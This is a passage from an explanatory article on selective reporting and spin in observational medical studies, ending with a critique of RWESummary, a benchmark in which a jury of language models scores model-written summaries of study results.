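| Harms missing or played down | 34 (27%) | A switch to a skin patch was "well tolerated", though 45 of 116 patients had adverse events and 13 of them stopped treatment |
| Selective reporting | 15 (12%) | Online therapy reduced obsessive-compulsive symptoms, with no mention that quality of life did not improve |
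| Safety claimed from a non-significant result | 15 (12%) | An acid-reducing drug was "well tolerated", though 16% of patients had adverse events possibly due to it |
| Equivalence claimed from a non-significant result | 13 (10%) | Mortality was "statistically similar" with two types of heart valve, at a hazard ratio of 1.21 (0.79 to 1.86) |
| Benefit claimed from a non-significant result | 7 (5%) | Automated chest compression gave "a higher rate of survival", at an odds ratio of 1.69 (0.79 to 3.63) |

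Authors who mishandled a non-significant result more often treated it as proof of safety or equivalence than as proof of a benefit. A system that checks summaries only for non-significant results presented as benefits would miss the more common mistake.

These percentages depend on judgement. Readers may disagree about whether an omission is selective reporting or sensible brevity, and an abstract with one poor phrase may be balanced overall, as Lazarus and colleagues acknowledge. The studies they reviewed were also small, with a median of 130 patients, and about a third had no comparison group or an unclear one. The percentages might be higher or lower for large database studies. The researchers did not count causal language as spin if a study used propensity scores, so they would not have counted it in the GLP-1 study.

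In *Moderate to high levels of spin in studies*, Akrivos, Claizergues and colleagues (2026) applied the same classification to 25 papers comparing open and keyhole versions of a shoulder operation. They found spin in 80% of the papers, close to the earlier figure, but selective reporting in 48%, four times the earlier figure. They judged whole papers instead of abstracts, and eight of the papers were reviews, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

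*Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm* (Bernal-Delgado and Fisher, 2008) examined a sample of 363 randomized trials published in 2003 and found harms reported in 243 main texts but only 135 abstracts. Observational studies are often the main source of evidence on rare or delayed harms, so a similar gap in their abstracts would matter at least as much.

### Causal claims in conclusions

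Causal language was the most common kind of spin in Lazarus and colleagues' sample, and it is the easiest to study on a large scale. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, trained a language model on 3,061 labelled sentences to recognize causal claims such as "leads to" or "is effective in". They treated hedged claims such as "may reduce" as correlational. The model found at least one causal claim in the conclusions of 31.0% of 81,132 abstracts. The published version, *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?* (2026), covers 91,933 conclusions and reports a rate of 31.7%.

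The denominator excludes conclusions with neither a causal nor a correlational claim, such as those that only made recommendations. With those included, the share is about a quarter. The share is lower than the 53% that Lazarus and colleagues found, partly because they read the whole abstract and used a broader definition, which included phrases like "this study shows that". The classifier also makes mistakes. Its F1 score in testing, which accounts for both missed claims and false alarms, was 0.89 out of 1.

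Wang and Yu did not compare the conclusions with the full texts or judge whether the evidence supported a causal claim, so some of the 31% may be justified. But after adjusting for study design, journal and topic, they found that the odds of a causal claim were about 1.9 times as high in papers from Italy as in papers from the United States. Causal claims were also more common when the first and last authors had published fewer observational studies. Differences in the strength of the evidence could explain part of this variation, but probably not all of it.

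Authors also increasingly use abstracts to recommend action. *Science or advocacy?* examined 45,807 abstracts from ten leading journals in epidemiology and public health and found that the share with policy claims rose from 17.6% to 35.8% between 1990 and 2024. A recommendation to change an exposure usually assumes that the exposure causes the outcome, even if the results section reports only an association.

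### Selection by importance and selection by result

An abstract has to leave out most results, so its selection can be unrepresentative without being biased. Authors may include an outcome because it matters most to patients, or because they named it as the primary outcome before they saw the data. In either case they would have included it whatever the result. They select by result when they would have left an outcome out if its p-value had been different. Kavvoura and colleagues concede that researchers and editors may present what they find most interesting, and that epidemiologists usually test an association because they have some reason to expect it.

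That concession weakens their main comparison more than it may seem. Suppose each article has 15 results, and the authors chose two of them in advance as the main ones. Because they designed the study around those two, each has an 80% chance of being significant, compared with 57% for each of the other 13. The full text will then contain about nine significant and six non-significant results. If the authors always put the two main results in the abstract, both will be significant in 64% of articles, and the median abstract will have two significant results and no non-significant ones. These are the medians that Kavvoura and colleagues found, even though the authors in this example ignore p-values when they write the abstract.

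None of the surveys by Pocock, Chavalarias and Huber recorded which outcomes the studies' authors had considered most important beforehand. Often this would have been impossible, since only five of the 99 full texts that Chavalarias and colleagues checked by hand specified a primary outcome. Without a plan, a reader cannot verify that the authors chose results for the abstract by importance, even if they did.

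A plan to report the most important outcomes would not explain the sharp drop at 0.05 in Gøtzsche's 17 p-values, because an outcome with p = 0.049 is no more important to patients than one with p = 0.051. The results must have influenced some step, but that step could have been the analysis, for example if researchers tried several sets of confounders until one gave p < 0.05, or the journal's decision to publish. The drop therefore does not show that authors left finished results out of their abstracts.

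Another approach is to choose one association and check how often studies that report it mention it in their abstracts. In *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias*, Duyx, Swaen and colleagues (2019) looked for every cohort study that reported an association between diesel exhaust and bladder cancer anywhere in its text. They searched broadly for diesel and cancer, then read the full articles. Of the 28 studies they found, only 12 mentioned the bladder in the abstract, title or keywords, including three that did so only in keywords added automatically by a database. The pooled relative risk was 1.10 (0.97 to 1.25) for those 12 studies and 1.03 (0.96 to 1.11) for all 28.

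The studies that mentioned bladder cancer prominently found a stronger association, which is consistent with selection by result, but the evidence is weak. If the pooled figures are treated as simple weighted averages, the other 16 studies averaged about 1.00. That is only about 1.2 standard errors below the average for the 12 that mentioned it prominently, so chance could explain the difference. The 12 studies were also larger, with about 370 cases each compared with about 66 in the other 16, based on the number of cancers expected if diesel had no effect. Having few cases is a good reason to leave bladder cancer out of an abstract, whatever the study found.

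Duyx and colleagues suggest that selection by result is most likely for outcomes that nobody particularly expected to be related to the exposure. Routine database studies often measure many such outcomes. If most experts believe in an association, or are arguing about it, a null result is newsworthy and will probably reach the abstract.

The classification by Lazarus and colleagues can distinguish selection by importance from selection by result in some cases. Adverse events that led 13 of 116 patients to stop treatment are clearly important, so omitting them is hard to justify as selection by importance. For a less obvious outcome, such as quality of life after online therapy, the best evidence would be a plan written before the study. Comparisons with protocols can therefore test for selection by result more directly, but only a minority of observational studies have one. Only 39 of the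 128 articles reported a study registration.

### Models that read only the abstract

A language model that receives only the abstract can summarize only the results the authors chose to include there. For a typical article in Kavvoura's sample, it would receive two of 15 relative risks, both significant. Its summary could report both accurately, omit nothing from the abstract and still leave readers unaware of the article's six non-significant results. The model can tone down causal wording, but it cannot restore a harm that the abstract never mentioned. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) investigated a separate risk, spin in the wording, by giving 22 language models abstracts of randomized trials.

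Selection also affects which studies a model finds. A system that searches titles, abstracts and keywords for diesel and bladder cancer would miss 16 of the 28 studies found by Duyx and colleagues. Even if it summarized the other 12 accurately, it could still report a relative risk of 1.10 instead of 1.03. Duyx and colleagues recommend that journals let authors list every exposure and outcome as a keyword, which would make the studies findable without lengthening the abstract. A model would still need the full text to summarize their results.

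## Published results compared with protocols and complete database analyses

If researchers measure 20 outcomes and their article reports 12, comparing the article with its abstract shows only which of the 12 appear in the abstract. Finding the other eight requires a record that does not depend on what the researchers chose to publish. One is the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a study begins. Another is a complete set of results, which other researchers can produce if they have the data.

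### Protocols of clinical trials

The protocol method comes from randomized trials, because ethics committees keep the plans for these trials on file. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) searched the 1994 and 1995 files of the committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. They found 274 protocols for randomized trials, 102 of which had led to at least one journal article. They counted 3,736 outcomes in the protocols and articles for these 102 trials, a median of 27 per trial, and graded how well the articles reported each one.

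| Grade | What the articles give |
|---|---|
| Full | Enough for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies: group sizes, the size of the effect and its precision |
| Partial | Some of these numbers, but not enough for a meta-analysis |
| Qualitative | Only a p-value or a statement about significance |
| Unreported | Nothing, although the protocol or the methods section lists the outcome |

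The model-written summary of the GLP-1 study gives seven p-values and no odds ratios, so it would be graded "qualitative". In the median trial, half of the efficacy outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes were not fully reported. Of the trials that measured efficacy, 71% omitted at least one efficacy outcome entirely.

Chan and colleagues tested whether the results influenced the reporting by classifying each trial's outcomes as significant or non-significant, and as fully or incompletely reported. They calculated an odds ratio for each trial and pooled the ratios. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant efficacy outcomes as for non-significant ones (1.4 to 4.0), and 4.7 times as high for significant harms as for non-significant ones (1.8 to 12.0). At these ratios, a trial that fully reported half of its non-significant outcomes would fully report 71% of its significant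 efficacy outcomes and 82% of its significant harms. A journal's preference for significant studies can't easily explain this, because Chan and colleagues compared outcomes within the same published trial.

The method is weakest for unreported outcomes, because they usually have no known p-value and only 11 trialists told Chan and colleagues whether theirs had been significant. The analysis therefore excluded 22% of efficacy outcomes and 36% of harms. It mostly compares fully reported outcomes with incompletely reported ones, so it reveals less about results that were omitted entirely. The estimate for harms is also based on only 18 trials. Chan and Altman (2005), in *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, found a similar odds ratio for efficacy (2.0) but a much smaller one for harms (1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.5).

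Trialists' answers were a less reliable guide to unreported outcomes than their protocols. Of the 49 trialists who replied, 42 denied having any unreported outcomes, although all 42 had some. When Chan and colleagues sent the trialists a list of unreported outcomes, 23 gave reasons for omitting efficacy outcomes. Seven cited a lack of significance, seven a lack of clinical importance and seven a lack of space. By the trialists' own account, then, they omitted some outcomes because of the results and others because they considered them unimportant.

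Of the 82 trials that defined a primary outcome, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy in primary outcomes between protocol and article. The articles for 26 trials demoted a primary outcome, those for 20 omitted one, and those for 11 introduced one that did not appear in the protocol. Only two trials had formally amended a primary outcome.

*Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* (Dwan, Altman and colleagues, 2008) covered 16 projects that had followed studies from their approval. Five compared protocols with articles, and their odds ratios for full reporting ranged from 2.2 to 4.7. The other 11 looked at whether studies were published at all. Journals published between 60% and 98% of studies with positive results, but between 19% and 85% of those with negative results. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013) added four projects, none of which compared outcomes with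 protocols.

In the projects that recorded this, authors had never submitted 63% to 100% of the unpublished studies to a journal. Song and colleagues (2009) found the same pattern in pooled data. Among studies followed from the start, the odds of publication were 2.78 times as high for positive studies, but among manuscripts already submitted, they were only 1.06 times as high (0.80 to 1.39). The selection happens mainly while people decide what to write up, a job a language model takes over when it summarizes an automated study.

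### Why observational studies are harder to check

Four of the five protocol comparisons covered only randomized trials. The fifth, by Hahn and colleagues, followed applications to a British ethics committee, and just two of its 15 published studies were randomized. Six of the 15 had stated a primary outcome in advance, and four of those reported it consistently. Hahn and colleagues suspected substantial selective reporting but found the protocols too vague to measure it.

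Trialists must recruit patients before they have any results, but a database of routine records already contains the outcomes. A researcher can therefore run an analysis, see the results and then write the plan. If an article doesn't report an outcome such as fractures, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the researchers never analysed it or analysed it and left it out.

Checking whether whole studies were published is easier, but the evidence on observational studies is mixed. A project that followed 285 studies approved in Oxford found an odds ratio for publishing significant results of 3.79 (1.47 to 9.76) among observational and laboratory studies, and 0.84 (0.34 to 2.09) among randomized trials. The two ratios differ by about 2.25 standard errors on the log scale (p = 0.02). But an Australian project in the same review by Dwan and colleagues found a stronger preference for significant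 results among clinical trials than among all its quantitative studies combined. Publication bias may well be worse in observational research, but these two projects are not enough to establish that.

### Every comparison of depression treatments

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, produced a complete set of results instead of using protocols. They chose 17 treatments for depression, including psychotherapy and electroconvulsive therapy, and 22 outcomes such as stroke, nausea and fractures. Comparing each treatment with the other 16 for every outcome gives 17 × 16 × 22 = 5,984 questions, with each pair of treatments counted once in each direction. They ran these comparisons in four American insurance databases, skipped those with fewer than 2,500 people in either group, and published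 all 17,718 remaining hazard ratios.

Every comparison followed the same rules. The analysis excluded patients who had already had the outcome and followed the rest from the start of one of the two treatments, normally until treatment stopped. An algorithm selected the confounders for the propensity score from tens of thousands of recorded characteristics, whereas researchers usually choose them by hand. The analysis then compared patients within ten groups with similar scores.

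To address possible criticism that mass production lowers the quality of each study, Schuemie and colleagues give the example of stroke in people taking the antidepressants duloxetine or sertraline. Their hazard ratio was 1.13 (0.81 to 1.61). An earlier study, which used 74 hand-picked characteristics and compared the two drugs' entire classes, had found 1.01 (0.90 to 1.12). The results agree, but the newer interval is so wide that it would also have agreed with many other results.

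A better check was to test outcomes whose true effects were known. The researchers used 52 negative controls, which are outcomes that no depression treatment should cause, such as ingrown nails. They also wanted outcomes with a known effect, but real ones are hard to use because doctors try to prevent side effects they expect. So they created artificial ones by adding simulated cases to negative controls until the true hazard ratio was 1.5, 2 or 4.

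The errors on these controls determine how much to correct the other estimates. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the controls' log hazard ratios are 0.05 too high on average and vary by another 0.10 beyond what chance would explain. A drug has a hazard ratio of 1.20, with a standard error of 0.06 on the log scale, so its uncalibrated interval is 1.07 to 1.35. Calibration subtracts 0.05 from the log estimate and raises the standard error to √(0.06² + 0.10²), or 0.117. The hazard ratio becomes 1.14 (0.91 to 1.43) and is no longer significant. The actual method also lets the error vary with the size of the true effect.

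Schuemie and colleagues found that calibration made the databases agree better. I², a measure of disagreement beyond chance, was below 0.25 for 58% of comparisons before calibration and 83% after. Their results also matched four of five findings from randomized trials.

The exception was bupropion, which caused fewer sexual problems than other antidepressants in trials. In one database, people who started bupropion had a higher risk of decreased libido than those who started sertraline, with a calibrated hazard ratio of 1.43 (1.09 to 1.89). Guidelines suggest bupropion for patients who have sexual side effects on other drugs, so the groups probably differed before treatment. Negative controls such as nail conditions are unlikely to detect this difference because they do not affect which antidepressant doctors choose, so a complete set of results can still include wrong ones.

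Schuemie and colleagues deliberately did not correct for multiple testing. A reader with one question can look up that one result, and a reader searching for the smallest p-values can correct for the known number of tests. Without correction, about 886 of the 17,718 results would be significant even if the intervals were perfectly calibrated and no treatment differed from any other.

### How much of the gap is selective reporting

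Schuemie and colleagues used software to extract 59,196 odds ratios, hazard ratios and similar estimates from the abstracts of 24,027 observational studies. More than 80% were significant. A plot of these estimates shows a sharp boundary at p = 0.05 and a shortage of small effects. The researchers' own results had neither feature, but the researchers don't report what percentage of them were significant, so the size of the difference is unclear.

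A rough calculation shows how strong selection would have to be for 80% of the results in abstracts to be significant. If half of all calculated results were significant, each significant result would need to be four times as likely as a non-significant one to reach an abstract. If only a fifth were significant, it would need to be 16 times as likely. In the Oxford project, researchers published 60% of the studies with significant results and 34% of the others, a ratio of about 1.8. Selection that strong would raise the share of significant results from 50% to only 64%, or from 20% to 31%.

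Selective reporting within published studies could explain much of the rest. Schuemie and colleagues call the pattern publication bias, but they searched only abstracts, so they could not distinguish an unpublished result from one that appears in a table in the article but not in its abstract. In Kavvoura's sample, articles contained many non-significant results that their abstracts omitted. Schuemie's software also missed statements such as "we found no association" because it required a number with a confidence interval or a p-value.

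Some of the gap may have causes other than reporting. Schuemie and colleagues point out that researchers may test hypotheses likely to be true, and that confounding can make false associations significant. Their own study compared treatments for the same disease, which often differ little, whereas the literature includes exposures with large effects. They also compared calibrated estimates, which usually have wider intervals, with published estimates that were mostly uncalibrated. A fairer comparison would use uncalibrated results and the full text of published articles on the same pairs of treatments.

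The sharp drop in results just above p = 0.05 is stronger evidence of selection than the 80%. Well-chosen hypotheses and confounding both increase the number of significant results, but neither would cause such a drop. As with Gøtzsche's 17 p-values, though, the selection could have happened during analysis rather than reporting.

### Choosing among analyses of the same outcome

Researchers can report every outcome and still report selectively, because each outcome has many possible estimates. A crude estimate compares the groups as they are, and an adjusted estimate accounts for confounders such as age. In 2008, Peters and Mengersen examined the selective reporting of adjusted estimates. Suppose researchers calculate crude estimates for 30 foods, then adjust and publish in full only those that look significant. A reviewer who pools only adjusted estimates, which is normally sensible, will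 miss most of the null results.

One test for selective reporting compares crude estimates from studies that also report an adjusted estimate with crude estimates from studies that do not. If the results had no influence on which studies report adjusted estimates, the two sets should be similar. *Reporting on covariate adjustment in randomised controlled trials* cites two analyses of observational studies that made this comparison, and the pooled crude effects differed in both. This is consistent with selective reporting, but studies with adjusted estimates may also differ from the others in size, quality or population.

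Readers of reviews often cannot tell whether the pooled estimates from observational studies were adjusted or unadjusted. *Synthesis methods used to combine observational studies and randomised trials* found that 108 of 132 meta-analyses did not specify which kind they had used.

Researchers can also adjust an association in many ways. Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015), in *Assessment of vibration of effects due to model specification*, measured how much the choice of adjustments affects the results. They used an American health survey to relate 417 variables, such as nutrients and pollutants, to the risk of death, and selected 13 further variables as possible adjustments. An analysis can include or leave out each of the 13, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible models for every association.

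For 31% of the 417 variables, the estimates at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the analyses pointed in opposite directions, which Patel and colleagues call a Janus effect, after the two-faced Roman god. One form of vitamin E, for example, was associated with a higher risk of death in some models and a lower risk in others. A researcher studying such a variable could find an analysis to support whichever conclusion they wanted.

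The 31% counts changes in direction, not changes in significance. If a variable has no real association with death, its hazard ratio might move from 0.98 to 1.02, which is hardly a contradiction. Some of the 8,192 models are also less defensible than others. For example, if salt raises blood pressure and blood pressure causes strokes, adjusting for blood pressure hides part of salt's effect on strokes. *Consideration of overadjustment bias in guidelines and tools for systematic reviews* describes this as a common mistake. *Interpreting the results of observational studies*, which examines red meat and mortality, takes a more realistic approach by recording the choices made in published studies and aiming to run only plausible and justifiable analyses.

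Schuemie and colleagues consider the freedom to tailor each analysis one of the main reasons observational results fail to replicate. Automated systems could reduce that freedom by using fixed defaults. But a clinician who can edit the design and order the study again within hours can also keep the version with the best answer. A language model that receives only the final table will summarize that version and omit the others.

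### What reporting guidelines require

The STROBE checklist for observational studies has 22 items. Vandenbroucke and colleagues ask authors to give unadjusted and adjusted estimates with their confidence intervals, to explain which confounders they adjusted for and why, and to report other analyses, such as those of subgroups. Authors who follow these rules can't report only whichever of the crude and adjusted results they prefer. But if a paper leaves an outcome out of both its methods and its results, a reader with the checklist can't tell that it is missing.

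*ROB-ME* (2023), by Page, Sterne and colleagues, helps reviewers assess the risk of bias from missing results in a meta-analysis. Suppose ten studies of a drug measured fractures but only six reported the result. After selecting the meta-analysis to assess, the reviewer identifies the four studies with missing results, then considers whether whole studies may be missing too. Finally, the reviewer judges whether these gaps could bias the pooled estimate and assigns a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

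Reviewers can look for missing results by comparing what researchers specified in advance with what they reported, according to *Investigation of Risk Of Bias due to Unreported and SelecTively included results*, a plan to apply a risk-of-bias tool to nutrition research. This works poorly for observational studies without a protocol. Saracini and Held (2025) point out in *Addressing Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta‐Analysis* that reviewers who find missing results also have few ways to correct for them.

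*Objective study validity diagnostics* (2025) proposes that researchers specify in advance which checks a database study must pass, including checks with negative controls. A failed check would then give them a reason to withhold an unreliable estimate, whether or not they like the answer.

Evidence that guidelines change practice is limited and comes from trials. *Reporting on covariate adjustment in randomised controlled trials* found slightly better reporting in journals that endorsed CONSORT, the reporting guideline for trials, than in other journals. The articles dated from December 2006, but the researchers checked the journals' policies in June 2008, so some journals may have adopted the guideline after publishing the articles. Journals that endorse guidelines may also attract more careful authors, in which case the difference would have existed without CONSORT.

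## A benchmark that defines completeness by a p-value threshold

STROBE and similar checklists guide people who write up studies, but a language model that turns a results table into a paragraph follows a prompt. Whoever runs the model needs a way to tell good summaries from bad ones. In June 2025, Mukerji and colleagues released RWESummary, a benchmark for this purpose and the source of the GLP-1 example. It is a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, one of which uses p-values to determine which results a summary must mention.

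All four authors worked at Atropos Health, which sells automated observational studies. According to the company's website, they used the benchmark to compare models for its own summarization tool, so the company had a practical reason to want an accurate ranking. It also chose the studies, wrote the prompts and set the standard for a product it sells. Tech Brew's *Study ranks AI models by how well they summarize medical research* pointed out this vested interest when the benchmark appeared.

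### Thirteen studies and nine models

The test uses 13 studies that Atropos ran for clinicians and other clients. The code is public but the studies are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test on them. For each study, the model received the same kind of input as in the GLP-1 example. The input included every result, significant or not, so if an outcome is missing from a summary, the model left it out.

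The writing prompt instructed the model to write about 100 words in the style of two example summaries. The model was to mention relevant baseline differences without calling them significant. It was to report outcomes as significant if the p-value was below 0.05 and as non-significant if it was 0.05 or greater.

The two example summaries are not fully consistent with these instructions or with each other. The first, about drugs for inflammatory bowel disease, calls one group "significantly younger", which the instructions forbid, and reports higher or lower rates of three kinds of infection without estimates or p-values. The second, about pneumonia after colonoscopy, gives an odds ratio of 0.5 with its interval (0.00847 to 9.61) and a p-value of 1. Whether a model includes effect sizes will depend on which example it imitates. The published GLP-1 summary falls between the two, with seven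 p-values and no odds ratios.

Mukerji and colleagues tested three models from each of three companies:

- Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus
- Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro
- OpenAI: GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini

The makers of all nine models have since released much stronger ones, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model today. The scoring rules would still work with any model.

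Mukerji and colleagues proposed adding RWESummary to MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks from Stanford, but this does not seem to have happened so far. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) covers 37 benchmarks, and RWESummary is not one of them. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) maintains the underlying software, and its list of available tests, *Scenarios*, had no entry for RWESummary in June 2026. Nobody appears to have published RWESummary scores for newer models either.

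### Three yes-or-no questions

Three language models graded the summaries as a jury: o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were also among the nine models under test, so each graded its own summaries along with the others. A juror received the complete writing prompt, with the study's results, and the finished summary. It then answered three questions with a 1 for yes or a 0 for no:

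- **Direction of effect:** Does every effect in the summary go the same way as in the results?
- **Accurate numbers:** Does every number in the summary match the source, allowing for rounding?
- **Completeness:** Does the summary mention every significant outcome?

The jurors answered each question separately because they did worse in pilot tests when they graded everything at once. With 13 studies, nine models, three jurors and three questions, there were 1,053 verdicts. A model's score on each metric is the average of the verdicts it received.

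The completeness question comes with detailed instructions, which amount to this procedure:

1. Look through the study's outcomes for p-values.
2. If there are none, pass the summary.
3. For each outcome with a p-value of 0.05 or lower, check that the summary explicitly mentions a difference, or a higher or lower risk.
4. Ignore all other outcomes, which the summary may leave out.
5. Fail the summary if any outcome from step 3 is missing.

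In the body of their paper, Mukerji and colleagues describe the metric as covering "all meaningful outcomes". The jurors' instructions equate "meaningful" with p ≤ 0.05. Amrhein and colleagues want to abandon sorting results by such a threshold, and Ioannidis defends it only when the rules are set in advance.

The automatic pass in step 2 is a reasonable way to avoid errors on studies with nothing to test, but it can also pass summaries that omit a descriptive study's main result, because such studies often have no p-values. If a study only set out to find how many patients survive for five years, a summary could omit that figure and still count as complete. The same applies to a comparison that reports only confidence intervals, as some epidemiologists prefer. An interval from 1.10 to 1.78 excludes 1, which implies a p-value below 0.05, but jurors are instructed to look for a field labelled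 as a p-value.

### The scores

| Metric | Lowest score | Failed votes | Highest score | Failed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.82 | 7 of 39 | 1.0 | 0 of 39 |
| Direction of effect | 0.72 | 11 of 39 | 0.95 | 2 of 39 |
| Accurate numbers | 0.77 | 9 of 39 | 0.97 | 1 of 39 |

Mukerji and colleagues report the scores, from which the vote counts can be calculated. Each model received 39 votes per metric (13 studies times three jurors), so a score of 0.82 means 32 passes and seven failures.

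Seven failed votes could come from as few as three summaries, if the jurors mostly agreed, or from seven, if only one juror objected each time. If they came from three, the evidence that the worst model really omits more than a model with a perfect score is weak. The two would differ on three studies, and when two equally good models differ on three studies, one of them will do worse on all three a quarter of the time. Mukerji and colleagues acknowledge that 13 studies are too few and call the results provisional.

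Mukerji and colleagues conclude that the summaries were generally complete. Completeness has the best scores of the three metrics, but this may be partly because, under this rule, a summary cannot fail if the study had no significant outcomes. They do not report how many of the 13 studies had none. If there were five, 15 of each model's 39 votes would be automatic passes. The worst model's seven failures would then come from the other 24 votes, a failure rate of 29% instead of 18%.

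MedHELM's jurors rated accuracy, completeness and clarity on a five-point scale, without a p-value rule for completeness. Completeness scored lowest, averaging 3.4 to 3.8 depending on the juror, compared with 3.9 to 4.4 for accuracy and 4.7 to 5.0 for clarity. MedHELM used different tasks, such as writing clinical notes and answering patients' questions, and mostly different models. Still, the tasks alone are unlikely to explain why completeness was the models' weakest point in one setting and their strongest in the other. The narrow definition of completeness probably accounts for some of the difference.

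The numbers metric may even encourage omission, because a summary fails if any number in it is wrong. The published GLP-1 summary contains 20 numbers, counting dates. Adding the seven odds ratios and their intervals would bring the total to 41. If a model gets each number wrong 1% of the time, independently, the shorter version fails 18% of the time and the longer one 34%. The added results would not raise the completeness score, since none of the seven outcomes is significant. A company that chose its model by these scores would tend to favour one that reports fewer numbers.

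Mukerji and colleagues also note that they did not adapt the prompts to individual models and that they used the inputs and prompts of their own product, so the scores may not carry over to other systems. They recommend checking the jury against human reviewers, which matters because a juror that fails to detect a missing result would raise a model's completeness score.

### How the benchmark ranks an omission against other errors

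Mukerji and colleagues combined the three metrics and the time each model took, from 2.2 to 22.8 seconds, into one ranking. They rescaled each measure so that the worst of the nine models got 0 and the best got 1, multiplied each by a weight, added the results and rescaled the total. They gave direction of effect the highest weight because they considered it worse to report a protective effect as a harm, or the reverse, than to give an inaccurate number or omit an outcome.

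In a talk that the software company Arize AI published in September 2025, Mukerji went further and called a reversed comparison "the worst possible mistake" (Arize AI's *Atropos Health’s Arjun Mukerji, PhD, Explains RWESummary*). This is hard to dispute for a single result, since a doctor who reads that a drug prevents fractures when it causes them is worse off than one who reads nothing about fractures. But a reversed effect leaves a sentence that a reader or reviewer can question, perhaps because it contradicts the odds ratio printed next to it, while an omitted harm leaves no such sentence. The right weights for the two errors therefore also depend on how often each gets past the people who check the summaries, which the benchmark does not measure.

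The rescaling also changes the effective weights. The best and worst models are seven votes apart on completeness and nine apart on direction, so one extra failed vote lowers a model's completeness score by a seventh of the scale but its direction score by only a ninth.

According to Tech Brew, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 99% and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 94%. The 100% means that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the nine models, but it still made mistakes, and its direction score of 0.95 was the highest of any model. Google Cloud's *Gemini is up to 32% more accurate and >98% faster*, a customer story about Atropos, advertises 100% accuracy for Gemini's summaries, but no model scored that high on direction or numbers in RWESummary.

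Which model ranks first depends on how the scores are scaled and weighted. Mukerji and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash wins outright if the top of the scale for direction and numbers is a perfect score instead of the best observed score. If the weight for speed goes from 3 to 6, Gemini 2.0 Flash wins. Speed can therefore compensate for errors, including omissions, even though a doctor who has waited hours for a study is unlikely to mind another 20 seconds for the summary.

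### The rules applied to the GLP-1 study

None of the seven outcomes in the GLP-1 study has a p-value of 0.05 or lower, so any summary of it passes the completeness test. The verdicts on the invented summaries below are inferred from the published prompts. Mukerji and colleagues did not report testing such summaries on the jury, and a juror might not follow its instructions exactly.

A summary that gives only the sizes of the two groups would count as complete, even though it omits all seven outcomes. It should also pass the other two tests, because it reports no effect that could point the wrong way and its two numbers are correct.

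Another summary might read: "GLP-1 drugs were associated with fewer admissions for bronchiectasis (odds ratio 0.624, p = 0.065)." The numbers match the source, and the direction is right because an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds in the GLP-1 group. The jurors' instructions allow a summary to describe a non-significant effect as "no difference" but do not require it. This summary therefore appears to pass all three tests, although the writing prompt required the model to report such an outcome as non-significant. A juror might object, since jurors can see the writing prompt, but the direction question limits them to evaluating direction, and none of the three questions covers whether the model followed its instructions.

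A third summary could read, "GLP-1 drugs made no difference to admissions for bronchiectasis." The jurors' instructions explicitly allow this, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower odds to 3% higher, so the study does not come close to showing equivalence. In the abstracts that Lazarus and colleagues read, wrongly claiming no difference was more common than claiming a benefit.

The benchmark would therefore score a summary the same whether it omitted the bronchiectasis result, presented it as a finding, presented it as proof of no effect, or gave the estimate and explained how uncertain it was.

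The rule matters when an outcome is significant. Suppose again that the GLP-1 group had significantly more admissions for gout. A summary that left out gout would fail, as it should. But "admissions for gout differed between the groups" would pass, because the jurors only have to find a difference and the sentence gives no direction that could be wrong. The reader would not learn which drug is worse for gout.

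The two prompts also conflict on p-values of exactly 0.05, which the writing prompt classes as non-significant and the jurors' prompt counts as significant. A model that follows its instructions and writes "no significant difference in gout (p = 0.05)" would therefore fail the completeness test. This should be rare. If the software rounds p-values near the threshold to three decimal places, as in the example, only values between 0.0495 and 0.0505 become 0.05, which happens about once in 1,000 tests when there is no true difference.

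### The case for the rule

The rule's main advantage is that it is explicit. Two people who apply it to the same table will list the same outcomes, whereas they might argue about which outcomes are "meaningful". Mukerji and colleagues also published the full prompts, so others can find the gaps described above. In many benchmarks, jurors rate completeness from one to five and decide for themselves what completeness means.

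The completeness rule also catches omissions that other checks miss. In the invented study of the heart drug, the summary that left out the increase in fractures contained only true sentences, so a test that compared its claims with the source would find nothing wrong. ProCARE, the automated study system by Fan and colleagues, lets a claim into the final report only with an "evidence certificate". That should help keep out unsupported claims about stroke, but certificates for the claims in a report can't reveal a claim that is absent. The completeness rule would fail the heart drug summary, and would also fail it if the missing result were a benefit.

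Finally, the rule takes little effort to apply. Software can list the required outcomes without any medical knowledge, and a juror only needs to look for them in a 100-word paragraph. This matters at the scale companies now plan. In April 2026, Atropos Health announced a workflow that had produced about 33 million outcome evaluations, along with some 5,000 narrative summaries that went through clinical and statistical review before release. The company plans to have more than two billion studies by the end of 2026, according to Becaris Publishing, which is also leading an outside peer review of the collection. People cannot check millions of summaries. Mukerji said in his talk that a human should stay in the loop, and an automatic test could at least help that person decide which summaries to read first.

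How well the rule protects against omitted harms, though, depends on the size of the study. If the heart drug study had included half as many patients and found the same odds ratio for fractures (1.35), the confidence interval would run from about 0.98 to 1.85 and the p-value would be about 0.06. The estimated harm would be the same, but a summary could leave it out and still count as complete. Rare and serious harms are the most likely to miss the significance threshold in this way.

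In studies with many outcomes, the rule has the opposite problem. If a study tested 400 outcomes and the drug affected none of them, a summary would have to mention about 20 false positives to pass, which is hardly possible in 100 words.

### Other ways to define completeness

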